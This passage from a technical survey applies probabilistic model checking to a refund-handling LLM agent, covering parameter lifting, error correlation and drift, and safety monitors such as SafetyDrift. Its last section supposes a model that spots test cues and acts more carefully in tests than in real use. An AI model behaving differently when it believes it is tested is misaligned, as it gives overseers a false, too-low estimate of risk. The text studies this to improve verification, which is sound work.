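and $x$ cancels. The risk is 4.3% at every setting, and a stricter check only makes the agent try more often. An interval model in which the two pass rates range over 0.5 to 1 and 0.05 to 0.1 gives a risk between 2.2% and 8.2%. It would lead the engineers to believe that the setting matters.

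Parameters don't always tighten the result. In the original refund agent, each parameter applies to a single state, and the worst-case values of $p$, $q$ and $m$ can occur together, so maximizing the formula over the Hoeffding intervals gives the same 23.7% as robust value iteration.

A parameter can also stand for a decision the scaffold makes. Suppose the scaffold hands a ticket to a person with probability $h$ before each round, and can't tell clear tickets from ambiguous ones, so $h$ is the same for both. Meeting the 1% target on ambiguous tickets takes an $h$ of about 0.60, which would also send about 72% of clear tickets to a person. Jansen and colleagues explain that finding a rule for a controller that sees only part of the situation is in general equivalent to finding suitable parameter values.

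### Parameter lifting

Often the engineers only want to know whether the requirement holds for every value in some region, such as every $x$ from 0.3 to 0.7. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) introduced parameter lifting to check this without computing the formula.

The method first gives each state its own copy of every parameter, so the copies can vary independently. It then replaces each copy with a choice between its lowest and highest values in the region. The result is an ordinary MDP whose scheduler makes these choices in each state. The MDP's worst case is at least as bad as that of any chain in the region, so if the MDP meets the requirement, every chain in the region does too.

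In the broken-promise example, the scheduler picks 0.7 for the first call and 0.3 for the second, which gives 0.49 again. Lifting tightens this bound by splitting the region into pieces and checking each one separately, because the two copies of the parameter can't differ by much within a small piece.

| Pieces of the range 0.3 to 0.7 | Largest bound over all pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
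| 4 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.275 |
| 16 | 0.2625 |

Four pieces are enough to prove a limit of 0.30, but no number of pieces can prove a limit of exactly 0.25. The method needs box-shaped regions and transition probabilities that only rise or only fall as each parameter increases, which Jansen and colleagues consider mild conditions.

Quatmann and colleagues report that lifting handles models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, and that it can quickly classify at least 95% of a parameter region as safe or unsafe. In a longer paper, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) explain that Storm keeps this fast by building the lifted model once as a template and filling in new numbers for each piece of the region. Storm first computes a result with fast approximate arithmetic, then confirms it with exact fractions.

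The main limit on lifting is the number of boxes it must check. Halving the range of each of 15 parameters gives 32,768 boxes, and Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters unless the links between copies of the same parameter matter little. Strong links can slow lifting even with one parameter. On a 33-state model of a self-stabilizing network protocol, lifting classified 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only 2% more in the next hour, while a general solver for polynomial inequalities classified at least 99% within 15 seconds. On a two-parameter model of a circuit, lifting was faster.

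If the model has free choices as well as parameters, lifting produces a two-player game. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) extends lifting to models with random waiting times, which suit requirements such as "no wrong refund within ten minutes". The method divides time into small steps and lifts the resulting MDP. Dividing time was the main computational bottleneck.

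They also separate four questions that are easy to confuse. For a requirement such as "at most 5%", one can ask whether it holds:

- for every scheduler and every parameter value
- for some single scheduler, whatever the parameter values
- for every scheduler, if the parameters may adapt to it
- for at least one scheduler and one parameter value

A safety case for the refund agent needs the first of these, because the shop controls neither the tickets nor the true error rates. The second suits scaffold design choices, such as when to involve a person. A positive answer to the last question shows only that the agent could be safe.

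### How hard the problem is, and how long formulas get

Jansen and colleagues survey the complexity results. Deciding whether any parameter values satisfy a threshold is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. This class of problems is called ETR, for the existential theory of the reals, and is at least as hard as NP. The result holds even for chains without loops whose transitions are labelled only with $x$ and $1-x$. With a fixed number of parameters, the problem for Markov chains takes only polynomial time, so it is tractable for the refund agent's three parameters.

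The length of the formula can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters but only polynomially with the number of states. An agent with 20 steps, each with its own failure rate $x_i$, succeeds with probability $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_{20})$. This product fits on one line, but multiplying it out gives about a million terms. Loops make the expanded formula even longer. In a chain with ten working states and two outcomes, where every transition is possible and has its own parameter, the denominator alone has about ten billion terms.

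Tools keep formulas short by cancelling common factors and eliminating states in a good order, though finding the best order is hard. They can handle large models when there are few parameters. For a circuit with about 300,000 states, Jansen and colleagues report a formula of 4,640 terms, computed in about 90 seconds. For a diagnostic network with 76 variables and 200 parameters, the formula had 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds. Splitting a model into fragments and solving each one separately can speed up the computation by several orders of magnitude.

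A parametric model of an agent should have only a few parameters. A model learned from logs may have hundreds of estimated transition probabilities, and a formula with a parameter for each would be unreadable. The formula stays manageable if parameters stand only for a few quantities that the engineers can change or expect to drift, and all other quantities are fixed numbers.

### Putting data into the formula

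The formula's parameters are estimated from tests, so their values have sampling error. FACT, a tool by Calinescu and colleagues, computes a confidence interval for each unknown transition probability from the observed counts, then finds the smallest and largest values of the formula within those intervals. If all the intervals jointly hold with 95% confidence, so does the resulting range.

Having the formula first can make the range narrower. Dividing the top and bottom of $pm/(pm+q)$ by $p+q$ gives

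$$f = \frac{sm}{sm + 1 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{p}{p+q},$$

where $s$ is the share of settled proposals that are wrong. The tests found 40 wrong proposals among 130 settled ones, and the check passed 5 of 50. The engineers now need two intervals instead of four or five, so each can have 97.5% confidence instead of 99%. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, the risk lies between about 0.8% and 14%, whereas the interval model gave 0.5% to 16.9% from the same tests.

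These methods assume that the parameters have fixed true values, but sometimes the values vary. Suppose the same scaffold serves hundreds of shops, and $p$, $q$ and $m$ differ between shops because their customers and products differ. The engineers want to know how likely a new shop is to exceed the limit, but they don't know how these values are distributed across shops.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the scenario approach, a technique from robust optimization. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the problem is undecidable in general and describes the workaround, which is to draw a finite number of parameter values, solve the ordinary MDP for each, and use the results to bound the probability that a new draw satisfies the requirement.

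In the simplest case, the engineers pick 59 shops at random and all of them meet the limit. If more than 5% of shops violated it, the chance of this result would be below $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. They can therefore claim with 95% confidence that a randomly chosen shop meets the limit with probability at least 95%. The number of parameters doesn't affect the calculation.

The method assumes that the new shop comes from the same population as the 59. For the same reason, past versions of a language model are a doubtful sample of future ones. The method also treats each shop's probabilities as exact, but the engineers estimate them from a limited number of tests. With 50 tests of the check per shop, some shops would look safe by luck.

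### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In the refund agent, "clear" and "ambiguous" are crude categories. An engineer could instead fit a statistical model that predicts $p$ and $q$ from features of the ticket, such as its length, the product category and the number of earlier attempts. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, analyze chains whose transition probabilities come from a linear model, a set of decision trees or a neural network. They ask how bad the result can get over a whole set of inputs, such as all patients over 65.

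They express this as an optimization problem with products of unknowns, which is hard to solve in general. Their method first bounds the outputs of the predictive model, uses those bounds to bound the transition probabilities, and then bounds the value of each state. With these bounds, a standard solver finds the true worst case up to 100 times faster than it does alone. Their case study comes from healthcare.

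This approach also keeps $p$ and $q$ linked, because one ticket determines both, whereas an interval model could combine the $p$ of the most confusing ticket with the $q$ of a different one. The result is exact for the fitted predictor, but it inherits every error the predictor makes about the language model. The worst ticket the search finds may be unlike any in the predictor's training data.

Chi and colleagues replace the long exact formula with a short approximate one. They sample parameter values, solve the model at each, and fit a low-degree polynomial that keeps the largest error at the sampled points as small as possible. If that error is $\lambda$, then with confidence $1-\eta$ the polynomial is within $\lambda$ of the true value on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the parameter region. The number of samples needed is

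$$\ell \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of values to fit. A quadratic in three parameters has ten coefficients, and $\lambda$ makes eleven. With $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ both at 0.05, this takes 560 samples, however many states the model has.

For the cloud service, a linear fit had a margin of 0.082, or about eight percentage points. That is tolerable for a success rate near 40%, but too large to check a 1% limit on wrong refunds. The excluded 5% of the region may also contain the values an engineer worries about. Chi and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover every parameter value, nor a value chosen for being the worst.

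They ran their tool on 2,997 benchmark problems, with a limit of 10 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. It solved 1,979, ran out of memory on 827 and ran out of time on 191. These runs used polynomials of degree zero, which are constants, so the count shows how many models the tool could sample but is little evidence of how well a polynomial fits. They also tested a method that searches for the best parameter values by dividing the region into smaller and smaller rectangles. Its variants solved at most 1,516 problems, but the standard version found a better value than the sampling method on 1,127 of the 1,339 problems that both solved, though most of the improvements were small.

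An engineer who wants only the derivatives doesn't need to compute the formula. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) estimates them from simulated runs. For each run, the method adds up the derivatives of the log-probabilities of the steps and multiplies the sum by the run's outcome. It then averages the results over many runs.

For the derivative with respect to $m$ in the refund agent, each wrong proposal that the check passes contributes $1/m = 10$, and each one it catches contributes $-1/(1-m)$, about −1.1. A run's score is the sum of these contributions if it ends in a wrong refund and 0 otherwise. For example, a run in which the check catches one wrong proposal and then passes another scores about 8.9. The average score converges to 0.41, the derivative found above, but slowly, because only one run in 23 has a nonzero score. Ten thousand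 simulated runs would give 0.41 with a margin of about 0.04.

Sampling has the advantage in large models because its computing time depends on the length of a run, not on the number of states. Gall and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated chains with 100 parameters and up to about 260,000 states. At that size, the exact method took more than 200 seconds to compute a single set of derivatives, while a million sampled runs gave nearly the same answer in far less time. They also used the derivatives to search for good parameter values in chains with 5,000 states, with a 100-second limit. The search progressed much faster with sampled derivatives than with exact ones, and as few as 10 or 100 runs per step gave the quickest early gains.

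The search can settle on a local optimum. The estimates are correct on average only if runs are certain to end. Simulation would be slow for an agent that can wait a very long time for a reply.

### Formulas for agent workflows

The test models in these papers are mostly circuits, protocols, patients and random graphs. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) gives closed formulas for systems built from language-model agents. If agent $k$ produces an acceptable output with probability $\rho_k$, a sequence of $n$ agents succeeds with probability $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n$. Two agents in parallel succeed with probability $\rho_i\rho_j$ if both outputs must be acceptable, and $1-(1-\rho_i)(1-\rho_j)$ if one is enough. A loop in which two agents take turns for $K$ rounds succeeds with probability $(\rho_i\rho_j)^K$.

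State elimination would give the same results for chains of these shapes. What Yang and Zhu add is a way to treat design choices as parameters. They assume that an agent's reliability rises with the number of tokens it may write, quickly at first and then more slowly:

$$\rho_j = (1 - e^{-\alpha_j X_j})(1 - e^{-\beta_j L_j})$$

Here $X_j$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_j$ is the number of output tokens, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how fast the agent benefits from each. They then derive the best way to divide a fixed budget of output tokens among agents in a sequence. At the optimum, giving one more token to any agent that already receives some would raise the logarithm of the reliability by the same amount.

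Their example divides 12,000 tokens among five agents. The agent slowest to benefit from more tokens gets about 4,200 and the fastest about 1,300. If reasoning is perfect, the formulas give the sequence a reliability of about 0.74, compared with 0.61 for an equal split. The values of $\beta_j$ are invented, and Yang and Zhu don't fit the reliability curve to any language model. A real agent may well get worse when it writes more, which the curve doesn't allow for.

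The formulas also assume that agents fail independently, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Adding a second agent in parallel therefore probably improves reliability less than the formulas predict.

The loop formula fits few scaffolds because it assumes that one mistake by either agent in any round ruins the result. More rounds therefore always make the system less reliable. If each agent has a reliability of 0.95, three rounds give a system reliability of 0.74. In the refund agent, a caught mistake only leads to another round, and the formula for that loop is $q/(pm+q)$, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

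## Whether the Markov assumption holds for agent runs

The exact, interval and parametric results for the refund agent all treat each visit to *try* as an independent draw from the same distribution, but the prompt also contains the language model's earlier rejected proposals. If those proposals affect what the model does next, the chain's transition probabilities are wrong for later visits, and so are the results calculated from them.

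An agent satisfies the Markov assumption over its full situations, because the next answer depends on the current prompt and not on how that prompt came about. The assumption can fail when a state abstraction groups prompts that have different odds for the next answer. Whether an agent is Markov therefore depends on the choice of states.

### What earlier mistakes do to the next call

A scaffold usually writes a failed tool call and its error message into the prompt, in the hope that the model will try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether it does. The experiment freezes a run just before a call, adds a call $a$ that fails along with its error message $o$, and compares the probability of writing the same call again with its probability before the failure:

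$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt before the failure and $\pi$ is the model's probability of writing the call. A positive $G$ means the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. $G$ was negative on average for all six models, on simulated tool calls and on program repair. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

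Most of the effect came from the text of the failed call: 83% of it remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. The models were very small by current standards (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), and Gumaan created the failures by altering correct calls, for instance by dropping a required argument.

Larger models also do worse after mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them earlier. The performance of strong models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. For three small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The effect on the refund agent could be smaller, or even reversed, because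 its scaffold reports a rejection, whereas nobody told these models that the earlier answers were wrong. Gumaan cites an earlier benchmark, MINT, in which feedback helped agents overall.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turned the harmful version into a small Markov model. The first attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p_0$. Every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$, because the failed attempts stay in the prompt. The probability of success within $K$ attempts is then

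$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

Yang applied this model to a vendor's report that its coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Setting $p_1$ to 0.113 reproduces the reported 81.2%, but this doesn't support the model, because one free parameter can always be fitted to one number.

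Differences between tasks could explain the same gap. Another coding agent restarted each attempt from a clean context, so its prompt contained no failed attempts. Yang calculates that it would solve 86.7% of tasks within five attempts if the attempts were independent, but it solved 49.5%. This gap is larger than the vendor's, and Yang attributes it to task difficulty, which the independence calculation leaves out.

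### A refund agent affected by its own mistakes

Suppose rejections do harm the refund agent on ambiguous tickets. Right after the check rejects a proposal, the model proposes another wrong refund with probability 0.60 and the right one with probability 0.25. With the remaining probability, 0.15, it proposes neither, and its probabilities then return to normal.

Let $x$ be the probability of ever paying a wrong refund from the normal state, and $y$ the same probability right after a rejection. Then

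$$x = 0.20\,(0.10 + 0.90y) + 0.35x, \qquad y = 0.60\,(0.10 + 0.90y) + 0.15x,$$

which gives $x = 0.074$ and $y = 0.154$. The true risk is 7.4%. Engineers who test each call on a fresh ticket never see a prompt with a rejection in it, so they get the original table and a risk of 4.3%.

Engineers get a better estimate by counting outcomes in complete runs, even with a single *try* state. Averaged over all the calls in such runs, the model proposes a wrong refund with probability 0.3125 and the right one with probability 0.394. Putting these into the formula $pm/(pm+q)$ gives 7.4%. This agreement is expected because Bazille and colleagues proved that, for this kind of question, a chain fitted by counting reproduces the fraction of sampled runs that failed.

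The same chain gives wrong answers to other questions. The table shows the probability of a wrong refund if the scaffold limits the number of rounds.

| Limit on rounds | Chain from isolated calls | One-state chain from whole runs | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| none | 4.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

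The chain fitted to whole runs spreads the extra mistakes evenly over all rounds, although none of them can happen in the first round. If the shop required a risk of at most 4%, it would wrongly rule out a limit of two rounds using this chain, and wrongly allow three rounds using the chain from isolated calls.

The one-state chain makes larger errors when the scaffold changes. If the scaffold hands a ticket to a person after the first rejection, the chain implies that 40% of ambiguous tickets would go to a person and 4.4% would end in a wrong refund, but the true figures are 28% and 3.1%. If the scaffold instead deletes rejected proposals from the prompt, and the model then has its normal odds in every round, the true risk drops to 4.3%. The chain cannot represent that change, so its estimate stays at 7.4%.

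Deleting the failure from the context may not restore the normal odds, though. Yang's formulas imply that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but they assume the retry is a fresh draw. In Gumaan's experiments, clearing the context led to the most repetition of any option, multiplying exact repeats by 2.6, because a model that always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer to the same prompt. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error worked better and removed 76% of the effect.

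### Adding history to the state

The remedy is to give the model a state for the situation after a rejection. In the PRISM program this takes a fifth value of `s`, and the check now sends rejected proposals there:

```
[ambiguous] s=0 -> 0.35:(s'=0) + 0.20:(s'=1) + 0.45:(s'=2);
[ambiguous] s=4 -> 0.15:(s'=0) + 0.60:(s'=1) + 0.25:(s'=2);
[check]     s=1 -> 0.90:(s'=4) + 0.10:(s'=3);
```

The range of `s` becomes `[0..4]`, and `[stop]` must apply only in states 2 and 3. With ambiguous tickets throughout, PRISM would then return the true risk for every row of the table.

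This requires more data. A run on an ambiguous ticket makes about 1.7 calls in the normal state but only 0.66 right after a rejection, so observing 200 calls after a rejection takes about 300 runs. Those runs use about 710 calls for proposals and another 220 for checks. Replaying recorded prompts takes fewer calls. The original tests produced 40 wrong proposals. A check that passes 10% of wrong proposals would reject about 36 of them, and each rejection supplies a realistic prompt for the next call. But 200 calls spread over 36 tickets carry less information than 200 calls on different tickets.

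The data needed grows quickly as a chain's memory gets longer. If the engineers wanted separate probabilities after one, two and three rejections, they would have about 277, 161 and 94 of every 1,000 runs to estimate them from. A first-order chain uses only the current state, and a second-order chain also uses the one before. With ten working states and two final outcomes, a first-order chain has 110 free probabilities, a second-order chain 1,100 and a third-order chain 11,000. Adding one well-chosen fact about the past, such as "the last proposal was rejected", is usually better than remembering whole states.

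### TraceToChain and its two tests

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain in April 2026. The software fits a Markov chain to recorded runs and then tests whether the data support it. It clusters the steps by their features using Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering, and chooses the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters are separated. It estimates the transition probabilities from Laplace-smoothed counts.

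One test compares memory lengths. The software fits a first-order and a second-order chain to the same runs. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the logarithms of the probabilities that the two chains assign to the data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ their numbers of free probabilities. The difference in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1).$$

The second term penalizes the longer memory for its extra parameters. A positive difference favors the first-order chain.

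The other test compares the distribution of the number of steps successful runs take with the one the fitted chain implies. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

In the refund agent with rejections, the memory test is much more sensitive than the timing test. The previous state shows whether the agent has just come from the check, so a second-order chain captures the effect exactly with two extra probabilities. With 50 runs on ambiguous tickets, $\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}$ would average about −15, which clearly rejects the first-order chain. In the timing test, the fitted chain puts 55% of successes within two steps, while the true figure is 66%. The KS test usually needs a few hundred successful runs to detect a gap of that size. Neither test can be run on isolated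 calls, because such calls have no order.

The experiments in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* show the same difference more clearly. The memory test rejected the first-order fit on all 15 sets of simulated runs from a second-order process, while the timing test alone rejected none. The combined procedure accepted the first-order fit on all 30 sets of 300 runs from a true first-order chain.

Passing both tests is only limited evidence that the Markov assumption holds. The memory test compares the last state with the last two, so it can miss an effect that builds up slowly over many steps. A data set may also be too small to reject a bad chain. The fit pools counts from early and late steps, although the transition probabilities may shift as the prompt grows. The timing test can reveal such a shift, and the runs can then be divided into phases that are fitted separately.

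### What TraceToChain computes from a fitted chain

Once a chain passes, the software calculates the probability of success within $d$ steps in closed form. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and $r$ the probability of succeeding directly from each. Then

$$R(d) = e^{\top}(I - Q^{d})\,N\,r, \qquad N = (I - Q)^{-1},$$

where $e$ selects the initial state. The entry $N_{ij}$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ starting from $i$. For the original refund agent on ambiguous tickets, $R(d)$ approaches 95.7% as $d$ grows, which is 1 minus the 4.3% risk.

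A second formula bounds the effect of a small change to the scaffold. If $Q$ changes by $\varepsilon\Delta$ and all the probability it loses goes to failure, the chance of eventual success changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert N\rVert^2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert + C\varepsilon^2,$$

where each norm is the largest row sum of absolute values and $C$ is a constant computed from the same quantities. The bound is safe but can be very loose. If the refund agent's check passed 11% of wrong proposals instead of 10%, the bound would allow a drop of 5.1 percentage points in the success rate. The actual drop is 0.4 points. The software also computes a first-order estimate, $\varepsilon\,e^{\top}N\Delta N r$, which gives 0.4 and is far more useful here.

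Sampling error is also considerable. In chains modeled on seven agent frameworks, the 95% Dirichlet intervals for transition probabilities between unfinished states had median widths of 0.108 to 0.116, and the widest interval in each framework was between 0.24 and 0.34. The median widths of the bootstrap intervals were slightly smaller, at 0.084 to 0.103.

For the main validation, the researchers generated 400 runs per framework, fitted a chain to half of them and compared its success curve with that of the other half. The largest error at any step count was 0.053 across the seven frameworks, and the median was 0.048. With 200 test runs, sampling noise alone could produce errors of about that size, so the test could not have shown a much closer fit.

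But the runs were synthetic, drawn from a true Markov chain with noise added to the features. The result shows that the software can recover a chain when there is one, but the paper states explicitly that it doesn't show that real agents behave like one. The public data behind the seven frameworks lack the step-by-step features the software needs, and the paper leaves tests on real benchmark runs to future work. An error of five percentage points would also be too large to check a requirement of at most 1% wrong refunds.

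### Evidence from real runs

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested the Markov assumption on runs of a real model. They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, for 357 runs in total, and labeled every step with one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible, so the state already contains some history.

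A statistical test rejected the first-order chain (p < 0.001). Such a test detects tiny effects in large samples, so the size of the effect matters more. The first-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, the second-order chain 81.6% and the third-order chain 83.6%. Dhodapkar and Pishori then compared first-order and second-order versions of a monitor that warns of coming violations. They kept the first-order version because both caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs.

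That comparison could hardly have favored the longer memory, because the type of task alone predicts nearly every outcome. All 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 other runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any steps, would catch 97% of violations and raise false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The monitor uses a separate chain for each type of task, so most of its accuracy may come from knowing the type.

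A single chain fitted to all the tasks gives an agent at "mild" risk a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but an agent at "critical" risk only 29.5%. According to Dhodapkar and Pishori, this happens because "mild" states occur mostly in communication tasks, while "critical" ones occur in every type. Within each type, higher risk levels are more dangerous. A hidden difference between tasks thus breaks the Markov assumption much as memory does, because the earlier steps contain information about the type of task.

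Their chain also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, because its only final state is "violated", but 171 of the 357 runs ended without one. They avoid the problem by asking only about the next few steps, but adding a state for tasks that end safely would be the better fix.

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test instead compares two-step transitions in the data with those implied by the one-step probabilities. In the refund agent with rejections, the one-state chain implies that an agent in *try* will be at the check two steps later with probability 0.092, but the true average is 0.059. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this test, along with a memory test similar to the AIC test, to hidden states inferred from reasoning models. First-order chains performed best in the large majority of runs. Those states describe phases of a model's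 reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about chains whose states are tool calls and payments.

### Errors that occur together

The refund agent's risk also depends on how often the check passes the agent's own wrong proposals, which may be much more often than it passes planted ones. The gap could be especially large when the same language model writes and checks the proposals.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in success rate when the mistake is in the model's own output instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A scaffold that asks for a check within the same conversation leaves the proposal in the model's own output, where mistakes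 are harder to correct. A separate request with the proposal in the user's message should work better.

Presenting an error as the user's doesn't help much when the model made the mistake itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These errors are harder than average because the model had already missed them once, and in some cases it may not have known the right answer, but they are the errors that reach a check in practice.

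If the refund agent's check passes 30% of the agent's own wrong proposals instead of 10%, the risk rises from the original 4.3% to 11.8%. If the check passes 90% of them, the risk is 28.6%.

The benefit of a second check also depends on whether both checks miss the same wrong proposals. Suppose each check passes 10% of wrong proposals. If they err independently, both pass a wrong proposal 1% of the time, and the risk falls from 4.3% to 0.44%. If they always miss the same proposals, the risk stays at 4.3%.

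Dependence can also lower the risk. If the single check always passes wrong refunds on a tenth of ambiguous tickets and never on the rest, its average pass rate is still 10%. But repeated rounds give it no new chances to fail on the same ticket, so the risk drops from 4.3% to 3.1%. Engineers therefore can't tell from the separate rates alone whether assuming independence overestimates or underestimates the risk.

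### Bounds that hold under any correlation

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (June 2026) compute the highest probability of a policy violation that any correlation would allow, so they don't need to assume independence. The method analyzes the steps an agent has taken so far, before its next action. It needs no Markov assumption, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do later.

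In their example, an employee asks an agent to redact file *a*, combine it with file *b* and send the result to an outside vendor. A classifier estimates that *a* contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The message leaks data if *b* is sensitive, or if *a* is sensitive and the redaction fails. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%.

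The leak probability is at most 30%. The probability that two events both happen can be as high as the smaller of their probabilities, so sensitive data in *a* and a failed redaction can coincide with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one of two events happens is highest when they never overlap, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks messages with a leak probability of 30% or more would block this one only if it used the worst-case calculation.

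For longer runs, the method translates the agent's commands into logical rules in Datalog, a simple rule language. Copying a file passes on its sensitivity, and merging two files makes the result sensitive if either one was. It then searches over every joint distribution $\mu$ of the facts that obeys these rules:

$$R^* = \max_{\mu}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mu}(\text{violation}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_f \le \Pr\nolimits_{\mu}(f) \le u_f \ \text{ for each input fact } f$$

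The bounds $\ell_f$ and $u_f$ can come from a classifier or from a Clopper–Pearson interval on a tool's failure rate.

This is a linear program, but it has a variable for every combination of true and false facts, which is 64 for the example's six facts and about a trillion for 40. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, arranged in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. For 40 facts, this leaves 861 distinct entries. Every real joint distribution gives a permitted matrix, so the maximum over these matrices can be higher than the true worst case but not lower. If the engineers know that two facts are independent or positively correlated, they can add that as a constraint to tighten the bound.

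They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from one benchmark, Intercode, and 377 agent runs from another, ATBench. With limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on exact worst-case risk, the method blocked every run that exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the runs it blocked did exceed it. It took 221 milliseconds on average for Intercode and 303 for ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for correlation. On six analyses of cryptographic software, the new method was slower than Praline, at 1,927 milliseconds against 330.

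Simulation with independent events blocked only 60% of the Intercode runs above the 0.2 limit, mainly because it drew each input probability at random from between its bounds, not because it assumed independence. With the upper bounds instead, it blocked 95.8%. Assuming independence can also lead to blocking too many runs. In a variant where all the input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the runs that the simulation blocked at the 0.2 limit were actually above it, compared with 98% for the new method.

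These results measure how closely each method matches the exact worst-case calculation, not how well it prevents leaks. The researchers generated the input probabilities for both agent benchmarks at random and left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow. They also assume an attacker can't change the tools' failure rates.

The worst-case bound becomes useless on long runs. If an agent merges 100 files, each sensitive with probability 1%, the bound on the probability that at least one is sensitive is 100%, because the 100 events could be mutually exclusive. The probability would be 63% if the events were independent, and 1% if all the files contained the same data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means engineers still have to measure some of the correlations. The practical way to do this is to log the outcomes of successive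 checks on the same ticket and count how often they fail together.

### Changes in the model, the prompts and the users

Transition probabilities describe one language model, with one scaffold, serving one population of users. They no longer apply when any of these changes, and their confidence intervals don't account for such changes because they cover only sampling error.

Small changes to the text can have large effects. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after a model's mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Gumaan replaced a failed call with a description of the error, which an engineer might also do to save space in the prompt. After either change, a chain fitted to older runs would be wrong, even though its states and the scaffold's control flow would look the same.

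The users matter at least as much in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data. Their agent committed violations in 52% of all runs, but in only 3% of debugging runs and in 100% of communication runs. If a company deployed the agent for debugging and staff later began to use it for correspondence, the risk would rise sharply with no change to the model or the code. Engineers can protect against this by keeping the task type in the state and leaving its frequency as a free choice, as with the refund agent's tickets, as long as the new tasks belong to a type they have tested.

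Providers can also change a hosted model without notice. Engineers can detect changes inexpensively by tracking the token probabilities of a short fixed prompt, but this doesn't show which transitions have changed, and the fluctuations in GPT-4.1's probabilities suggest that false alarms are likely. Repeating the tests gives more information but costs more. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the check's pass rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, the engineers need about 200 wrong proposals from before the change and 200 from after it. Collecting each set of 200 takes about 1,000 calls on ambiguous tickets.

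### Differences between test and use

A test environment can bias the estimates even if nothing changes over time. Invented customers, round sums of money and a payment system that never declines a card may all reveal that a run is a test, and a language model that notices them might behave more carefully than it would with real customers. Suppose the refund agent proposes wrong refunds 20% of the time in tests but 30% in use, and right ones 45% of the time in tests but 35% in use. The true risk on ambiguous tickets is then 7.9%, while tests of the original agent still give an estimate of 4.3%. More test calls would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the bias.

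Replaying real prompts from the shop's logs removes many of the clues. It also covers the rejected proposals and odd phrasings that invented prompts leave out. But it can't reproduce a customer's reaction to an answer the agent never gave, so it suits single calls better than whole runs.

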